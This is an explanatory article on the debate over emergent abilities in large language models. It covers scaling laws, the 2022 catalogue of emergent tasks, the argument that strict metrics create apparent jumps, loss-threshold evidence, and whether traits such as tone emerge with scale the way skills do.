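# Emergent abilities in language models, and whether tone and personality emerge the same way

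## What is an emergent ability, and which abilities were said to be emergent?

An emergent ability of a large language model is a skill that small models lack and large ones have, and that nobody would have predicted from studying the small ones. The phrase became common in 2022, after researchers, most of them at Google, collected dozens of examples, such as adding three-digit numbers, answering exam questions on law and history, and unscrambling words. Other researchers soon disputed whether the jumps in ability were real. Language models also differ in tone, friendliness and other habits of reply, and it is not obvious whether these appear with size, as the skills are said to.

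### Training and scale

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Its behaviour depends on its parameters, which are adjustable numbers that start out random. Large models have billions of them. During training, a program runs text through the network, compares the network's probabilities with the token that came next, and adjusts each parameter slightly to make that token more probable. It repeats this over hundreds of billions of tokens. Programmers don't enter the rules of grammar or facts such as that apples grow on trees. They choose the learning procedure and find out afterwards what the resulting model can do, as the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University explains in a guide to the emergence debate.

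Researchers track progress with the per-token loss, the average penalty for the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens that actually came next. For a text of N tokens it is

L = −(1/N) · Σ ln p(token | all the tokens before it)

Lower loss is better. A model that gives the correct token a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69 on that token, and one that gives it a probability of one in a hundred has a loss of 4.6. Some papers instead use perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss L and contains the same information.

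Scale means how large the training effort is. People measure it in parameters, training tokens or training compute. The unit of compute is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation. People commonly estimate training compute by multiplying the number of parameters by the number of training tokens, then by six. GPT-3, which OpenAI published in 2020, has 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, so its training took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP.

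Loss falls very regularly with scale. On a graph with logarithmic axes, the points lie close to a straight line, which means that loss follows a power law. Each tenfold increase in compute reduces loss by about the same proportion, until it nears the floor set by the inherent randomness of text. The fitted curve is called a scaling law. In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) compare model size, data and training time to the ingredients of a chemical reaction, where a shortage of any one limits the gain from the others. They also point out that a developer can calculate beforehand what resources a given loss will require, which makes a very expensive training run seem less risky.

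This first stage, pretraining, produces a base model, which does little besides continue text. Later stages, called post-training, turn it into an assistant. Developers train it further on tasks phrased as instructions and on people's judgements of which replies are better. Most of the emergent abilities that researchers reported in 2022 were found in base models. To get a base model to do a task, researchers used few-shot prompting, in which they put a few solved examples before the unsolved one and let the model continue the pattern, without changing its parameters.

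### The word and its three tests

*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a survey by Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), traces the word "emergence" to George Henry Lewes in 1877. Machine learning took the idea from the physicist Philip Anderson's 1972 essay "More Is Different", which argued against the idea that someone who knows the fundamental laws can work out everything else from them. As the anniversary collection *Fifty years of 'More is different'* (2022) summarizes the argument, chemistry obeys physics, but nobody can infer the field of chemistry from physics. The essay does not seem to contain the word "emergence", according to the blog post *Polanyi and Emergence before "More is Different"* (2016). Anderson used the term later, in *Is Complexity Physics?* (1991), where he looked back on the essay and wrote of the "emergent property" of a new symmetry in a large collection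 of simple objects, with superconductivity as the standard case. He explained "emergent" as a philosophers' term for properties that do not preexist in a system.

The computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt did much to bring this idea into the discussion of language models. In *On The Risks of Emergent Behavior in Foundation Models* (2021), he agreed with a Stanford report that emergence was one of the two main themes of the new large models, but complained that the report had not followed the idea to its conclusion. A few months later, in *Future ML Systems Will Be Qualitatively Different* (2022), he defined emergence as qualitative change that arises from a quantitative increase in scale. He used a separate term, phase transition, for sharp changes, such as the chain reaction that starts when uranium reaches a critical mass. Specialisation is also emergent by his definition, but it develops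 gradually.

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) adapted Steinhardt's definition to a narrower purpose, calling an ability emergent if it "is not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". Taken alone, that definition would cover many abilities that improve slowly with size. CSET objects that it mentions neither suddenness nor unpredictability, although the rest of the paper requires both. With those two added, an emergent ability must be absent in smaller models and appear suddenly and unpredictably in larger ones.

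Absence means small models score no better than guessing, which is 25% on a four-option exam and close to zero when the model must write out a sum. Sharpness means the score stays near that level as scale grows, then climbs well above it past some threshold. Wei and colleagues call this a "phase transition" and treat it as part of emergence, whereas Steinhardt had treated the two as separate ideas. They do not say how narrow the range of scale must be for the climb to count as sharp. Unpredictability means the climb could not have been predicted by extrapolating from the scores of smaller models.

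Wei and colleagues write that emergent abilities are absent in smaller models and "thus" unpredictable, but this inference is weaker than it looks. Forecasters can't extrapolate from scores at chance level, but another measurement on the same small models might improve steadily and reveal where the threshold lies. Unpredictability therefore depends on the forecasting method, whereas anyone can read absence and sharpness off a graph, although critics dispute those readings by arguing that the choice of metric creates the jumps. Complexity scientists use a criterion that no graph of scores can establish. In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) reserve the word "emergence" for systems that reorganise in such a way that a simpler description is enough to predict them.

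Two looser uses of the term cause a good deal of confusion. In the first, an emergent ability is anything a model can do that nobody explicitly trained it to do. Berti and colleagues attribute this usage to the media. CSET describes a similar sense as the original one from the study of complex systems and considers it legitimate, but notes that it makes everything a neural network learns emergent. Subject-verb agreement would count, even though Wei and colleagues list it among the tasks on which performance rises smoothly with size, so calling an ability emergent in this sense doesn't imply that it appears at a threshold.

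In the other, personality is supposed to emerge when chatbots talk to one another. Live Science's *AI can develop 'personality' spontaneously with minimal prompting, research shows* describes work at Japan's University of Electro-Communications in which identical agents interacted without set goals and came to behave differently as they added past exchanges to their memory. The researchers assessed them with psychological tests and hypothetical scenarios. Chetan Jaiswal, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac University, told Live Science that the result is "a patterned profile created using training data" and easy to modify. Either way, the experiment varies the content of an agent's memory and doesn't compare smaller and larger models, so the three tests can't be applied.

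### Which abilities were on the list

Some months before the paper by Wei and colleagues, Ganguli and colleagues had pointed out that loss is predictable even though particular abilities are not. They see no contradiction, because any one task is a tiny part of what a model can produce. Performance on that task can change quickly while the whole changes slowly, just as the weather on a given day varies more than the seasonal average.

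Their clearest example is three-digit addition in GPT-3. Versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters get under 1% of the sums right, the 13-billion version gets 8%, and the 175-billion version gets 80%. Another is MMLU, a multiple-choice exam over 57 subjects, on which DeepMind's Gopher models score below 30% at the small sizes and 60% at 280 billion parameters. A third example, from Google's program-writing models, is less convincing because the models already had some of the ability before the jump. The share of generated programs that solved the given problem rose from 6% at 68 billion parameters to 13% at 138 billion, after very small gains over the previous hundredfold increase in size.

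Ganguli and colleagues also describe a kind of surprise that need not involve thresholds. A language model accepts any text as input, so an ability can go unnoticed in a finished model until somebody types the right prompt. For example, players of AI Dungeon, a fantasy game built on GPT-3, discovered that they could get it to discuss any topic. The unpredictability that Wei and colleagues describe instead concerns models that do not exist yet.

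Wei and colleagues gathered results of the first sort across several model families, including GPT-3, Google's LaMDA and PaLM, and DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla. The table below gives a selection. The threshold is the model size at which performance on a task was first clearly better than chance, or at which a technique first helped.

| Ability or technique | Model family | Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) |
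|---|---|---|---|
| Writing out steps for 8-digit addition, after fine-tuning | LaMDA | 40 million | 9 × 10¹⁹ |
| Classifying toxic comments | Gopher | 7.1 billion | 1.3 × 10²² |
| Three-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² |
| Arithmetic of similar difficulty | LaMDA | 68 billion | 10²³ |
| Following instructions, after fine-tuning | FLAN | 68 billion | 1.3 × 10²³ |
| Chain-of-thought prompting on maths word problems | LaMDA | 68 billion | 1.3 × 10²³ |
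| MMLU, average over 57 subjects | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| MMLU, 30 of the subjects | Chinchilla | 70 billion | 5 × 10²³ |
| MMLU, 26 of the subjects | Gopher | 280 billion | 5 × 10²³ |
| Word in Context | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

On a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, the accuracy of both GPT-3 and LaMDA stays near zero over several orders of magnitude of compute before it rises. LaMDA needs about four times as much compute as GPT-3 before its accuracy starts to rise. On MMLU, models of around 10 billion parameters or fewer do no better than guessing on average, while those between 70 and 280 billion do much better. Wei and colleagues found this striking because it could mean that models below a certain size can't answer a broad range of knowledge questions without access to outside documents.

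The Word in Context benchmark tests whether a model can tell the meaning of a word from its context. The largest GPT-3 did no better than chance on it when given one solved example. OpenAI's researchers suspected that the model's design or training objective was the cause, and proposed a model of similar size that reads text in both directions. Chinchilla also failed. Then PaLM, which kept GPT-3's basic design but used roughly eight times its compute, scored above chance at 540 billion parameters. The earlier models had failed because they were too small, not because of their architecture.

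Chain-of-thought prompting leads a model to write down intermediate steps before it answers. On maths word problems, it beats ordinary prompting only from about 10²³ FLOP upwards. Fine-tuning on instructions made models with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at unfamiliar tasks, and began to help near 10²³ FLOP. The threshold can also be at a size that was tiny even in 2022. Training a model to write out its working for eight-digit addition helps from 40 million parameters upwards.

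Most of the catalogue comes from BIG-bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks that many researchers contributed. Two of the co-authors sorted 210 of them by hand. They classed 58 as improving smoothly and 67 as emergent, 25 of these with GPT-3 or LaMDA and another 42 only with PaLM. On 45 tasks no model beat chance. The remaining 40 fitted no category, some because the scores were noisy and a few because larger models did worse. Just under a third of the tasks were therefore classed as emergent, though the sorting depended partly on judging what counts as near chance. Berti and colleagues count 137 abilities in the whole catalogue, including those from other benchmarks.

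No type of task dominated. The BIG-bench labels with the highest share of emergent tasks were analogical reasoning, word sense disambiguation, truthfulness, social reasoning and emotional understanding. Arithmetic and mathematics had relatively low shares, which surprised Wei and colleagues because some of the first examples of emergence were arithmetic tasks. Most labels covered fewer than twenty tasks, so the ranking is not very reliable.

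It is harder to tell how sharp the jumps were than the graphs suggest, because some model families have large gaps between sizes. The Gopher family has models of 417 million, 1.4 billion, 7.1 billion and 280 billion parameters, and the last two differ more than fortyfold in compute. Chinchilla has no model between 7.1 and 70 billion parameters, and GPT-3 has none between 13 and 175 billion. A score that rose steadily across such a gap would look the same as one that jumped. LaMDA gives better evidence because it has thirteen sizes. Its arithmetic improves sharply between 29 and 69 billion parameters, a fivefold difference in compute.

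BIG-bench came with an attempt to put a number on sharpness. Order the models by size, call their scores y₁ to yₙ, and compute

breakthroughness = (highest score − lowest score) / √median of (yᵢ₊₁ − yᵢ)²

linearity = (highest score − lowest score) / √mean of (yᵢ₊₁ − yᵢ)²

with a minus sign if the highest score belongs to a smaller model than the lowest. One giant step hardly affects the median but inflates the mean, so a curve with a single jump gets high breakthroughness and low linearity. Berti and colleagues use four models that score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% as an illustration. The range is 85 points and the median step is 10, which gives a breakthroughness of 8.5; linearity comes to about 2.1. Had the same four models climbed from 5% to 90% in equal steps, both numbers would be 3.

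Researchers have used the two measures to sort tasks. *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (2022) identifies 12 tasks with a linear pattern and 6 with a breakthrough pattern, and reports that performance on the 6 rises sharply once perplexity on held-out text drops below 8. But breakthroughness measures only how sharp a jump is, not whether anyone could have predicted it. It also depends on the spacing of the tested model sizes and on chance. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small networks on a counting task from hundreds of random starting points. With the same data and settings, some starting points produced a breakthrough curve and others a nearly straight one. The formula can also disagree with human judgment. Berti and colleagues report that a task on the periodic table ranked high for breakthroughness in BIG-bench,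 but Wei and colleagues' annotators classed it as smoothly improving, possibly because they were looking at other model families.

### A threshold belongs to a training recipe

The sizes in the table are not fixed. Wei and colleagues write that the scale at which an ability appears "is not an immutable property of the ability", and that better data, architecture or training could lower it. Their best evidence is 14 BIG-bench tasks on which the largest LaMDA (137 billion parameters) and the largest GPT-3 (175 billion) perform near chance, while a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters does better. That PaLM model was also trained with less compute, 2.9 × 10²³ FLOP against 5.5 × 10²³ for LaMDA and 3.1 × 10²³ for GPT-3. Wei and colleagues suggest that the reason may be PaLM's training text, which has more code and more languages than LaMDA's, or the way PaLM splits numbers into digits. Nobody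 has tested these differences one at a time, because it would cost too much.

The threshold for instruction following fell even faster from its first reported value of 68 billion parameters. Shortly afterwards, another group induced similar behaviour in an 11-billion-parameter model with a different architecture, which has separate parts for reading the input and writing the output. OpenAI's InstructGPT then added training on human feedback, and human raters preferred the answers of its 1.3-billion-parameter version to those of much larger models. The three studies measured slightly different things, and a rater's preference is a less demanding test than accuracy on unfamiliar tasks. Still, size alone cannot explain a threshold that fell about fiftyfold when the training method changed.

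The threshold also depends on how scale is measured. Gopher and Chinchilla both rise above chance on MMLU with their largest models, which used nearly the same compute, although Chinchilla's has a quarter as many parameters and trained on about four times as much text. The two models therefore share a threshold in FLOP but not in parameters. Loss is another possible measure. When Wei and colleagues plotted MMLU scores against perplexity on a set of Wikipedia articles, the curve had much the same shape as against compute, though they warn that perplexity and compute may not keep moving together as training methods change. There can also be thresholds in the training data. They cite earlier work in which a model of fixed size and compute acquired a grammatical rule only once the relevant examples were frequent enough in its training text.

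The table is therefore best read as a record of how models from 2020 to 2022 performed with the training recipes of the time. It is a poor guide to what a model with 13 or 70 billion parameters can do when trained with a newer recipe.

### What a model can do and what it tends to do

Everything in the catalogue is an ability, something a model either manages or fails to do. A trait, such as warmth or a readiness to agree with the user, is a stable tendency in how a model behaves when it could behave otherwise. Abilities and traits are easy to confuse when the subject matter is social. For example, Wei and colleagues list irony identification as an emergent task. It is an ability because a given sentence is either ironic or not. Speaking ironically to users is a matter of tone, and a model that identifies irony perfectly may never use it.

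The hardest test of emergence to apply to tone is whether smaller models lack it. Addition problems have right answers and a chance level of accuracy, so it is clear when a small model can't add. Friendliness has no right answer or chance level, and every coherent reply has some tone, even if it is a cold one. Incoherent replies make friendliness even harder to measure. If a very small model answers a personality questionnaire at random, its average score lands in the middle of the scale, which looks like moderate friendliness even though the model didn't understand the questions. If a larger model then gets a distinct score, what emerged with scale may be reading comprehension.

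Some traits may still have a threshold because they depend on an ability that has one. For example, a model can hardly be consistently tactful before it can tell what would hurt someone. If it gained that ability suddenly, its tact would seem to appear suddenly too, for reasons that have little to do with character.

Whether a change looks sharp depends on what it is plotted against. Wei and colleagues mostly compared models of different sizes, but developers can change a single model's tone through post-training while its size stays the same. A sudden change of tone might therefore show up against the number of training steps, or the share of a certain kind of example in the data, and be invisible on a graph of model size. Unpredictability also applies differently to tone. Developers who train a model to be polite can expect politeness without extrapolating from smaller models, so the interesting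 cases would be traits that nobody intended.

Results on truthfulness differ depending on whether a test measures a model's tendency to say true things or its ability to identify them. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, larger GPT-3 models were more likely to repeat human falsehoods. On a multiple-choice version, where the model only has to pick the true answer, Gopher models stayed at chance until the 280-billion-parameter model, which scored more than 20% above chance. Both results are called truthfulness, though the comparison is imperfect because they come from different model families.

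A tendency such as toxicity can be much easier to change than an ability. Wei and colleagues cite work at Anthropic in which larger models could produce more toxic continuations of provocative text, but a prompt with examples of helpful, honest and harmless conduct reduced the problem without further training. The small GPT-3 models, by contrast, failed at three-digit addition even with solved examples in the prompt.

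## Are the jumps created by the way performance is scored?

Nearly every jump in the 2022 catalogue is a jump in a score, which depends on the metric, the rule that turns a model's outputs into a number. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that the choice of metric creates many of these jumps. In their view, models improve steadily as they grow, but researchers score the outputs so strictly that the improvement doesn't show until late. The contributors to BIG-bench had already noticed that accuracy on a task can jump while the loss does not, and Wei and colleagues had discussed the possibility that the metric was responsible. Schaeffer and his co-authors turned the idea into a calculation and tested its predictions.

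### How a smooth loss can give a sudden score

The calculation starts from a scaling law. Suppose that the per-token loss L falls as a power of the number of parameters P:

L = (c/P)^a

where c and a are positive constants. For a single token, the loss is −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct token. Turned around, this gives

p = e^(−L) = exp(−(c/P)^a)

so p climbs towards 1 as the model grows, without a break anywhere. The power law is only an illustration, and any smooth decline in loss would do.

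Now suppose the task is a sum whose answer is k tokens long. The usual metric is exact match, which is 1 if every token is right and 0 otherwise. If the model's chance of getting one token right doesn't depend on whether it got the others right, then

exact match ≈ p^k

A more lenient metric is token edit distance, the number of tokens someone would have to insert, delete or replace to correct the model's answer. If we count only replacements, its expected value is k(1 − p), which falls linearly as p rises. For a five-token answer, the two metrics compare as follows.

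| Chance of each correct token (p) | Per-token loss | Exact match | Expected wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.20 | 0.002 | 3.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.031 | 2.5 |
| 0.7 | 0.36 | 0.168 | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.590 | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.951 | 0.05 |

Exact match rises by about 3 percentage points when p goes from 0.3 to 0.5 and by 42 when p goes from 0.7 to 0.9, although both changes remove one wrong token on average. A graph of exact match would therefore seem to show that small models can't add and large ones can, while a graph of wrong tokens would show steady progress.

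Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the independence assumption is false. A model that fails to carry a digit, for example, is likely to get the next digit wrong too. They keep the assumption because the resulting curves look like the published ones. But the assumption matters, because if a model always got either every token right or every token wrong, exact match would equal p and the effect would disappear.

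The formula also explains a late rise better than a steep one. Since p^k equals exp(−k(c/P)^a), a longer answer has the same effect as a larger c. On a graph with a logarithmic size axis, the five-token curve is the one-token curve moved to the right. If a is 0.5, it moves by a factor of 25 in parameters, but the climb from 10% to 90% takes a nearly 500-fold increase in size for any answer length. Accuracy can climb over a narrow range of sizes only if the loss on that task falls steeply. For GPT-3's accuracy on three-digit addition to rise from 8% to 80% as the model grew about thirteenfold, the per-token loss on the sums must have fallen about elevenfold, according to the formula. Average loss over ordinary text falls far more slowly, so a scaling law for text doesn't by itself explain the jump.

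Multiple-choice questions need a different argument, because the model only has to pick one option. BIG-bench's metric for them, multiple choice grade, is 1 if the model gives its highest probability to the correct option and 0 otherwise. On a two-option question, if the probability of the correct option rises from 0.45 to 0.55, the grade goes from 0 to 1. The Brier score, which in the two-option case is the squared difference between 1 and the probability of the correct option, would only improve from 0.30 to 0.20. But a test score averages the grades on many questions, so the metric can make it jump only if many of them go from 0 to 1 at about the same model size. If they do so at different sizes, the average rises gradually.

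### Tests too small to register success

Small test sets make the problem worse. When p is 0.3, a model gets the whole five-token answer right about once in 400 attempts. On a test of 100 questions, it has a 78% chance of scoring zero, and a researcher may conclude that the ability is absent. With 1,000 questions, the chance of a zero falls to 9%. Schaeffer and colleagues call this a lack of resolution, since a test with n questions can only measure success rates in steps of 1/n. Some BIG-bench tests are very small. One on logical arguments, which Wei and colleagues list as emergent, has 32 questions, so one lucky answer raises the score by about three percentage points.

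Gaps between model sizes add to the problem. When Schaeffer and colleagues did their experiments, OpenAI offered only four GPT-3 models, with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters.

### Marking GPT-3's sums again

Schaeffer and colleagues gave these four models two tasks, multiplying a pair of two-digit numbers and adding a pair of four-digit numbers, with two solved examples in each prompt. They scored the same outputs in two ways. Under exact match, the familiar jump appeared for answers of four or five digits. Under token edit distance, the models improved steadily with size. Because the outputs were identical, the difference must come from the scoring.

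"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also used a larger set of test questions. On this set, even the smallest model scored above chance on exact match, and accuracy fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as p^k predicts for an answer of k tokens that each have probability p of being right. This undermines the claim that small models lack the ability, since they do get some sums right, though very rarely.

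Berti and colleagues make two objections, one of which is that edit distance is a poor measure of arithmetic. A model that answers 4237 + 5487 with 2724 instead of 9724 has only one digit wrong but is off by 7,000. This is a good reason not to use edit distance to decide whether a model can add. It is a weaker objection to Schaeffer and colleagues' argument, which only requires that something in the outputs improve steadily before exact match does.

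Their other objection is that the graph for the larger test has a logarithmic vertical axis, which makes a rise from under 10% to nearly 100% look gentle. This seems right. Schaeffer and colleagues write that the claimed abilities "evaporate" with better statistics, but the curve would still have a steep part on an ordinary axis. The extra questions show that small models score above zero and that their low scores are about what the formula predicts, but adding them doesn't make the rise in exact match any less steep.

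Other critics attribute the jumps to the horizontal axis, which is usually logarithmic. Wei, in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, replotted GPT-3's arithmetic performance on a linear axis and still found a spike between 7 and 13 billion parameters. He also defends the logarithmic axis because developers scale models by multiplication. PaLM, for instance, has versions with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters. He accepts that the curve might be smooth with enough intermediate models, but argues that nobody could predict the rise by extrapolating from the flat stretch before it.

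### Does partial credit remove the jumps?

In 2022, Wei and colleagues took three tasks in which the model writes out its answer and scored them with every metric that BIG-bench provides. The jumps remained under all of them, including BLEU, ROUGE and BLEURT, which give partial credit for answers that resemble a reference text.

Schaeffer and colleagues reply in an appendix that partial credit doesn't make a metric smooth. BLEU counts the runs of one, two, three and four words that an answer shares with the reference, then takes the geometric mean of the four results. A perfect three-word answer contains no run of four words, so one result is zero, which makes the whole score zero. ROUGE-L-Sum, the version of ROUGE they examine, combines matching fragments from several reference texts. Its score dropped sharply in their simulations when the error rate per token rose from 5% to 10%. These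 are good reasons not to rely on BLEU or ROUGE as evidence that a jump is real, though the appendix doesn't cover BLEURT.

The per-token loss is better evidence, because it is the measure that is supposed to improve smoothly. Wei and colleagues measured the loss of the LaMDA models on six emergent tasks and found that it improved even among models that scored close to chance. This supports Schaeffer and colleagues' starting point, that small models make progress that doesn't show up under a strict metric. But on the three tasks with written answers, the loss curve also had an "elbow" at the model size where the error rate began to fall, and a strict metric can't cause a bend in the loss. In his later post, Wei describes a large kink in the loss for transliteration into the phonetic alphabet, and says it would have been hard to predict.

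On the multiple-choice tasks, loss on the correct option fell as the models grew, but so did loss on the incorrect options, because the larger models gave fewer extreme probabilities. The two losses began to separate only at a certain size, where accuracy rose substantially. A falling loss on the correct answer is therefore weak evidence that a model is learning to choose it. Wei and colleagues conclude that the smooth change in loss doesn't explain the jump or make it possible to predict where it will occur.

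### The BIG-bench count

Schaeffer and colleagues couldn't run the other model families with reported jumps, so they analysed the published results. They reasoned that if a jump comes from the model family and the task, it should appear under every reasonable metric. They scored the curves with BIG-bench's "breakthroughness" formula, which they renamed the emergence score. At most 5 of BIG-bench's 39 preferred metrics showed possible emergence. In a list that Wei had annotated by hand, emergent abilities appeared under only 4 metrics, and two of these, multiple choice grade and exact match, accounted for more than 92% of the cases.

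Berti and colleagues say a curve had to score above 100 on the emergence score to count as emergent, which they consider too strict. Their example of four imaginary models, which climb from 5% to 90% mostly in one leap, scores only 8.5. The formula divides the full range by the median step, and percentages can't span more than 100 points, so a score above 100 requires a median step of less than one point. Only a curve that is almost flat before it leaps can meet that standard. Berti and colleagues suggest that scores between 20 and 100 might count too, but their own example would still fail, so the formula may be a bigger problem than the cutoff.

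This objection doesn't affect the 92% figure, which comes from the hand-annotated list. Its weakness is that if most BIG-bench tasks are scored by exact match or multiple choice grade, most of the emergent ones will be too, whether or not the metric causes the jumps.

Schaeffer and colleagues also warn that among so many performance curves, a few will look like jumps through noise alone. BIG-bench has at least 220 tasks, with about 40 metrics per task and about 10 model families. They put the number of combinations at around a million, although those figures multiply to about 90,000, which is still enough to produce some jumps by chance.

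### The Brier score and the level of guessing

Their most direct test on BIG-bench used LaMDA, whose outputs were available. They picked tasks on which LaMDA's multiple choice grade jumped, and the jumps disappeared when they scored the same outputs with the Brier score.

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) argue in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* that this result comes from ignoring the score a model can get by guessing. For a multiple-choice question, the Brier score takes the squared difference between the model's probability for each option and the truth (1 for the correct option and 0 for the others), then adds these up. Lower is better. Suppose two models give the same probabilities whatever the question is. The first always puts its full probability on option A out of four, so it scores 0 when A is correct and 2 when it isn't, which averages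 1.5 if each option is correct equally often. The second gives every option 0.25 and scores 0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75. Going from 1.5 to 0.75 looks like steady progress on a graph, even though neither model's answers reflect any knowledge of the subject.

Du and colleagues therefore treat 0.75 as the score for guessing on a four-option test and count only improvements beyond it. When they applied this standard to the four LaMDA tasks that Schaeffer and colleagues had plotted, only the largest model beat guessing. This result assumes that Schaeffer and colleagues had divided the Brier score by the number of options, which Du and colleagues inferred from how low some of the values were. If they are right, the original graphs show that models first became less overconfident and learned something about the answers only at the largest size.

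They make a similar objection to the earlier finding that perplexity on the correct options falls smoothly across almost all BIG-bench tasks. Perplexity on the incorrect options also falls, and the two begin to diverge only late in training.

### A tipping point in the loss

Du and colleagues also trained their own models, with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, each on up to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese text. They saved a copy of each model about every 43 billion tokens, tested the copies on twelve datasets, and plotted the scores against pretraining loss instead of size. Models with the same loss got about the same scores, whatever their size.

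On eight of the datasets, including trivia, reading comprehension and common-sense questions, scores improved from the start as loss fell. The other four were MMLU, the Chinese exam collection C-Eval, and the English and Chinese versions of GSM8K, a set of maths word problems. On these, all three models scored at chance level until their loss fell to about 2.2, then began to improve. Another 28 models with up to 6 billion parameters, each trained on no more than 500 billion tokens, stayed close to chance on the same four.

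Du and colleagues tested whether the metric was responsible by rescoring MMLU and C-Eval using two continuous metrics, the Brier score and the probability the model gave to the correct option. The tipping point stayed in the same place. Before it, the models gave the correct option no more probability than chance, even though their loss on general text was falling. This is the best evidence against the view that the metric explains everything, because a model that was slowly improving at these exams should have given the correct options gradually more probability.

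They propose to define an ability as emergent if it is absent in models with higher pretraining loss and present in models with lower loss. That also explains why thresholds in model size move about. For a fixed amount of training text, suppose that loss follows L = L∞ + (c/P)^a, where L∞ is a floor that no increase in size can get below. If an ability appears once loss falls below some value η, the size at which it appears is

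P* = c · (η − L∞)^(−1/a)

Training on more text lowers a model's loss at a given size, so a smaller model can reach η. Du and colleagues mention that Meta's LLaMA-13B outperforms the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on MMLU with less training compute, because it was trained on more tokens and better-filtered text.

The loss threshold of 2.2 that Du and colleagues found is specific to their mix of text and way of splitting it into tokens, so the number doesn't carry over to other model families. They rescored only the two exam collections with continuous metrics. They didn't rescore GSM8K, where the p^k argument should be strongest because a model must write out a chain of steps. Berti and colleagues describe the improvement past the threshold as abrupt, but Du and colleagues write that performance "gradually climbs". The threshold is therefore a bend in the curve, which is a weaker finding than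 a sudden jump.

Later studies in Berti and colleagues' survey report mixed results. Gu and colleagues (2025) mixed synthetic biographies into web text and found sharp transitions in how well models learned the biographical facts, both as the models grew and as the share of biographies rose. These transitions also appeared in validation loss, a continuous metric. Sun and Wang (2025), by contrast, analysed two collections of 1,186 and 4,569 publicly ranked models and found no sharp transition on any of twelve benchmarks. But thresholds depend on the training recipe, so pooling thousands of models with different recipes would blur any threshold within a single family.

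### Jumps made on purpose

Schaeffer and colleagues knew of no reports of abrupt new abilities in image models, so they tried to produce them by changing how performance was scored. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct photographs. The average error fell smoothly as the networks grew, but the score jumped when they defined "reconstruction ability" as the share of images with an error below a chosen cutoff. With networks that classify handwritten characters, they produced a jump by giving credit only when a network got every image in a group right.

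These experiments prove that a metric can produce a convincing jump where nothing abrupt happens, but not that this explains the jumps on MMLU or phonetic transliteration. *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* also mentions tasks on which scores get worse over several model sizes before rising sharply. The formula p^k can't produce that pattern, since it never falls while p rises.

### Both a mirage and real

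The computer scientist Boaz Barak took an intermediate position in *Emergent abilities and grokking* (Windows on Theory, December 2023). He imagines an athlete learning to jump over a one-metre hurdle. The height she can jump increases steadily with training, but her chance of clearing the hurdle stays near zero for a long time and then rises quickly. Her progress would look gradual if her jumps were measured in centimetres.

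Barak nevertheless doesn't think that all emergent abilities are a mirage, because many real tasks, such as long chains of reasoning, succeed only if every step is right. Suppose a task has 20 steps and each one succeeds independently. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time will finish the task 12% of the time. At 99% per step, it will finish 82% of the time. A modest improvement in each step can therefore turn a model that is nearly useless for the task into a fairly dependable one.

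He adds that people often don't know how to break a task into simpler steps until somebody has solved it, so they don't know which smooth quantity to track. They may be able to forecast the loss of a model with ten times the compute but not which new tasks it will solve. Similarly, Tianshi Li of Northeastern University told Quanta Magazine (2024) that the work by Schaeffer and colleagues doesn't explain how to predict which metrics will show an abrupt improvement, or when, so in that sense the abilities remain unpredictable.

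### What survives

Schaeffer and colleagues show that a jump in exact-match score doesn't imply a sudden change in the model. For arithmetic, where much of the discussion began, they show that the small models already had some ability and were improving. A flat line on a small test is poor evidence that an ability is absent. They also cast doubt on much of the BIG-bench list, though mostly by showing that the metric could have caused those jumps, not that it did.

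Their argument doesn't establish that every jump has this cause, and they say the paper should not be taken to mean that language models cannot have emergent abilities. The thresholds on MMLU and C-Eval remain under continuous metrics, and the loss on some BIG-bench tasks also has kinks. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) similarly concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported cases but not all of them. The jumps also remain hard to predict in practice. A smooth metric helps forecasters only if they can use it to work out when the strict metric will rise, and Wei wrote that he had seen no substantial evidence that this can be done.

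Strict metrics can still be the right ones for some tasks. Wei gives the example of a user who asks what 15 + 23 is. The user wants 38, and it doesn't help that 37 is closer than −2.591. The same goes for a program that has to run or an account number that has to be correct. If a model is meant for such tasks, exact match is the metric that matters, and a late, steep rise in it is a real change for the user even if nothing sudden happened inside the model. But a translation or summary with a few mistakes is still useful, so a metric that gives it zero understates its value to users.

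So there is reason to add a fourth test to absence, sharpness and unpredictability, which is that the jump should still appear under a different metric. A jump that fails this test may still matter to users, but it isn't evidence of an abrupt change in the model. The test is fair only if the second metric measures the same ability, the researcher compares the results with the level of guessing, and there are enough questions to detect rare successes. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook-length theory of deep learning, recommends that researchers also vary the prompts, remove the solved examples, separate easy questions from hard ones, and look for an internal measure of progress that changes before the visible jump.

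The metric that replaces exact match can still be strict. Zhao and colleagues, for example, replaced exact match with the largest loss on any single token of the answer, which is continuous but high if even one token is badly wrong. The split they had found between successful and unsuccessful training runs remained.

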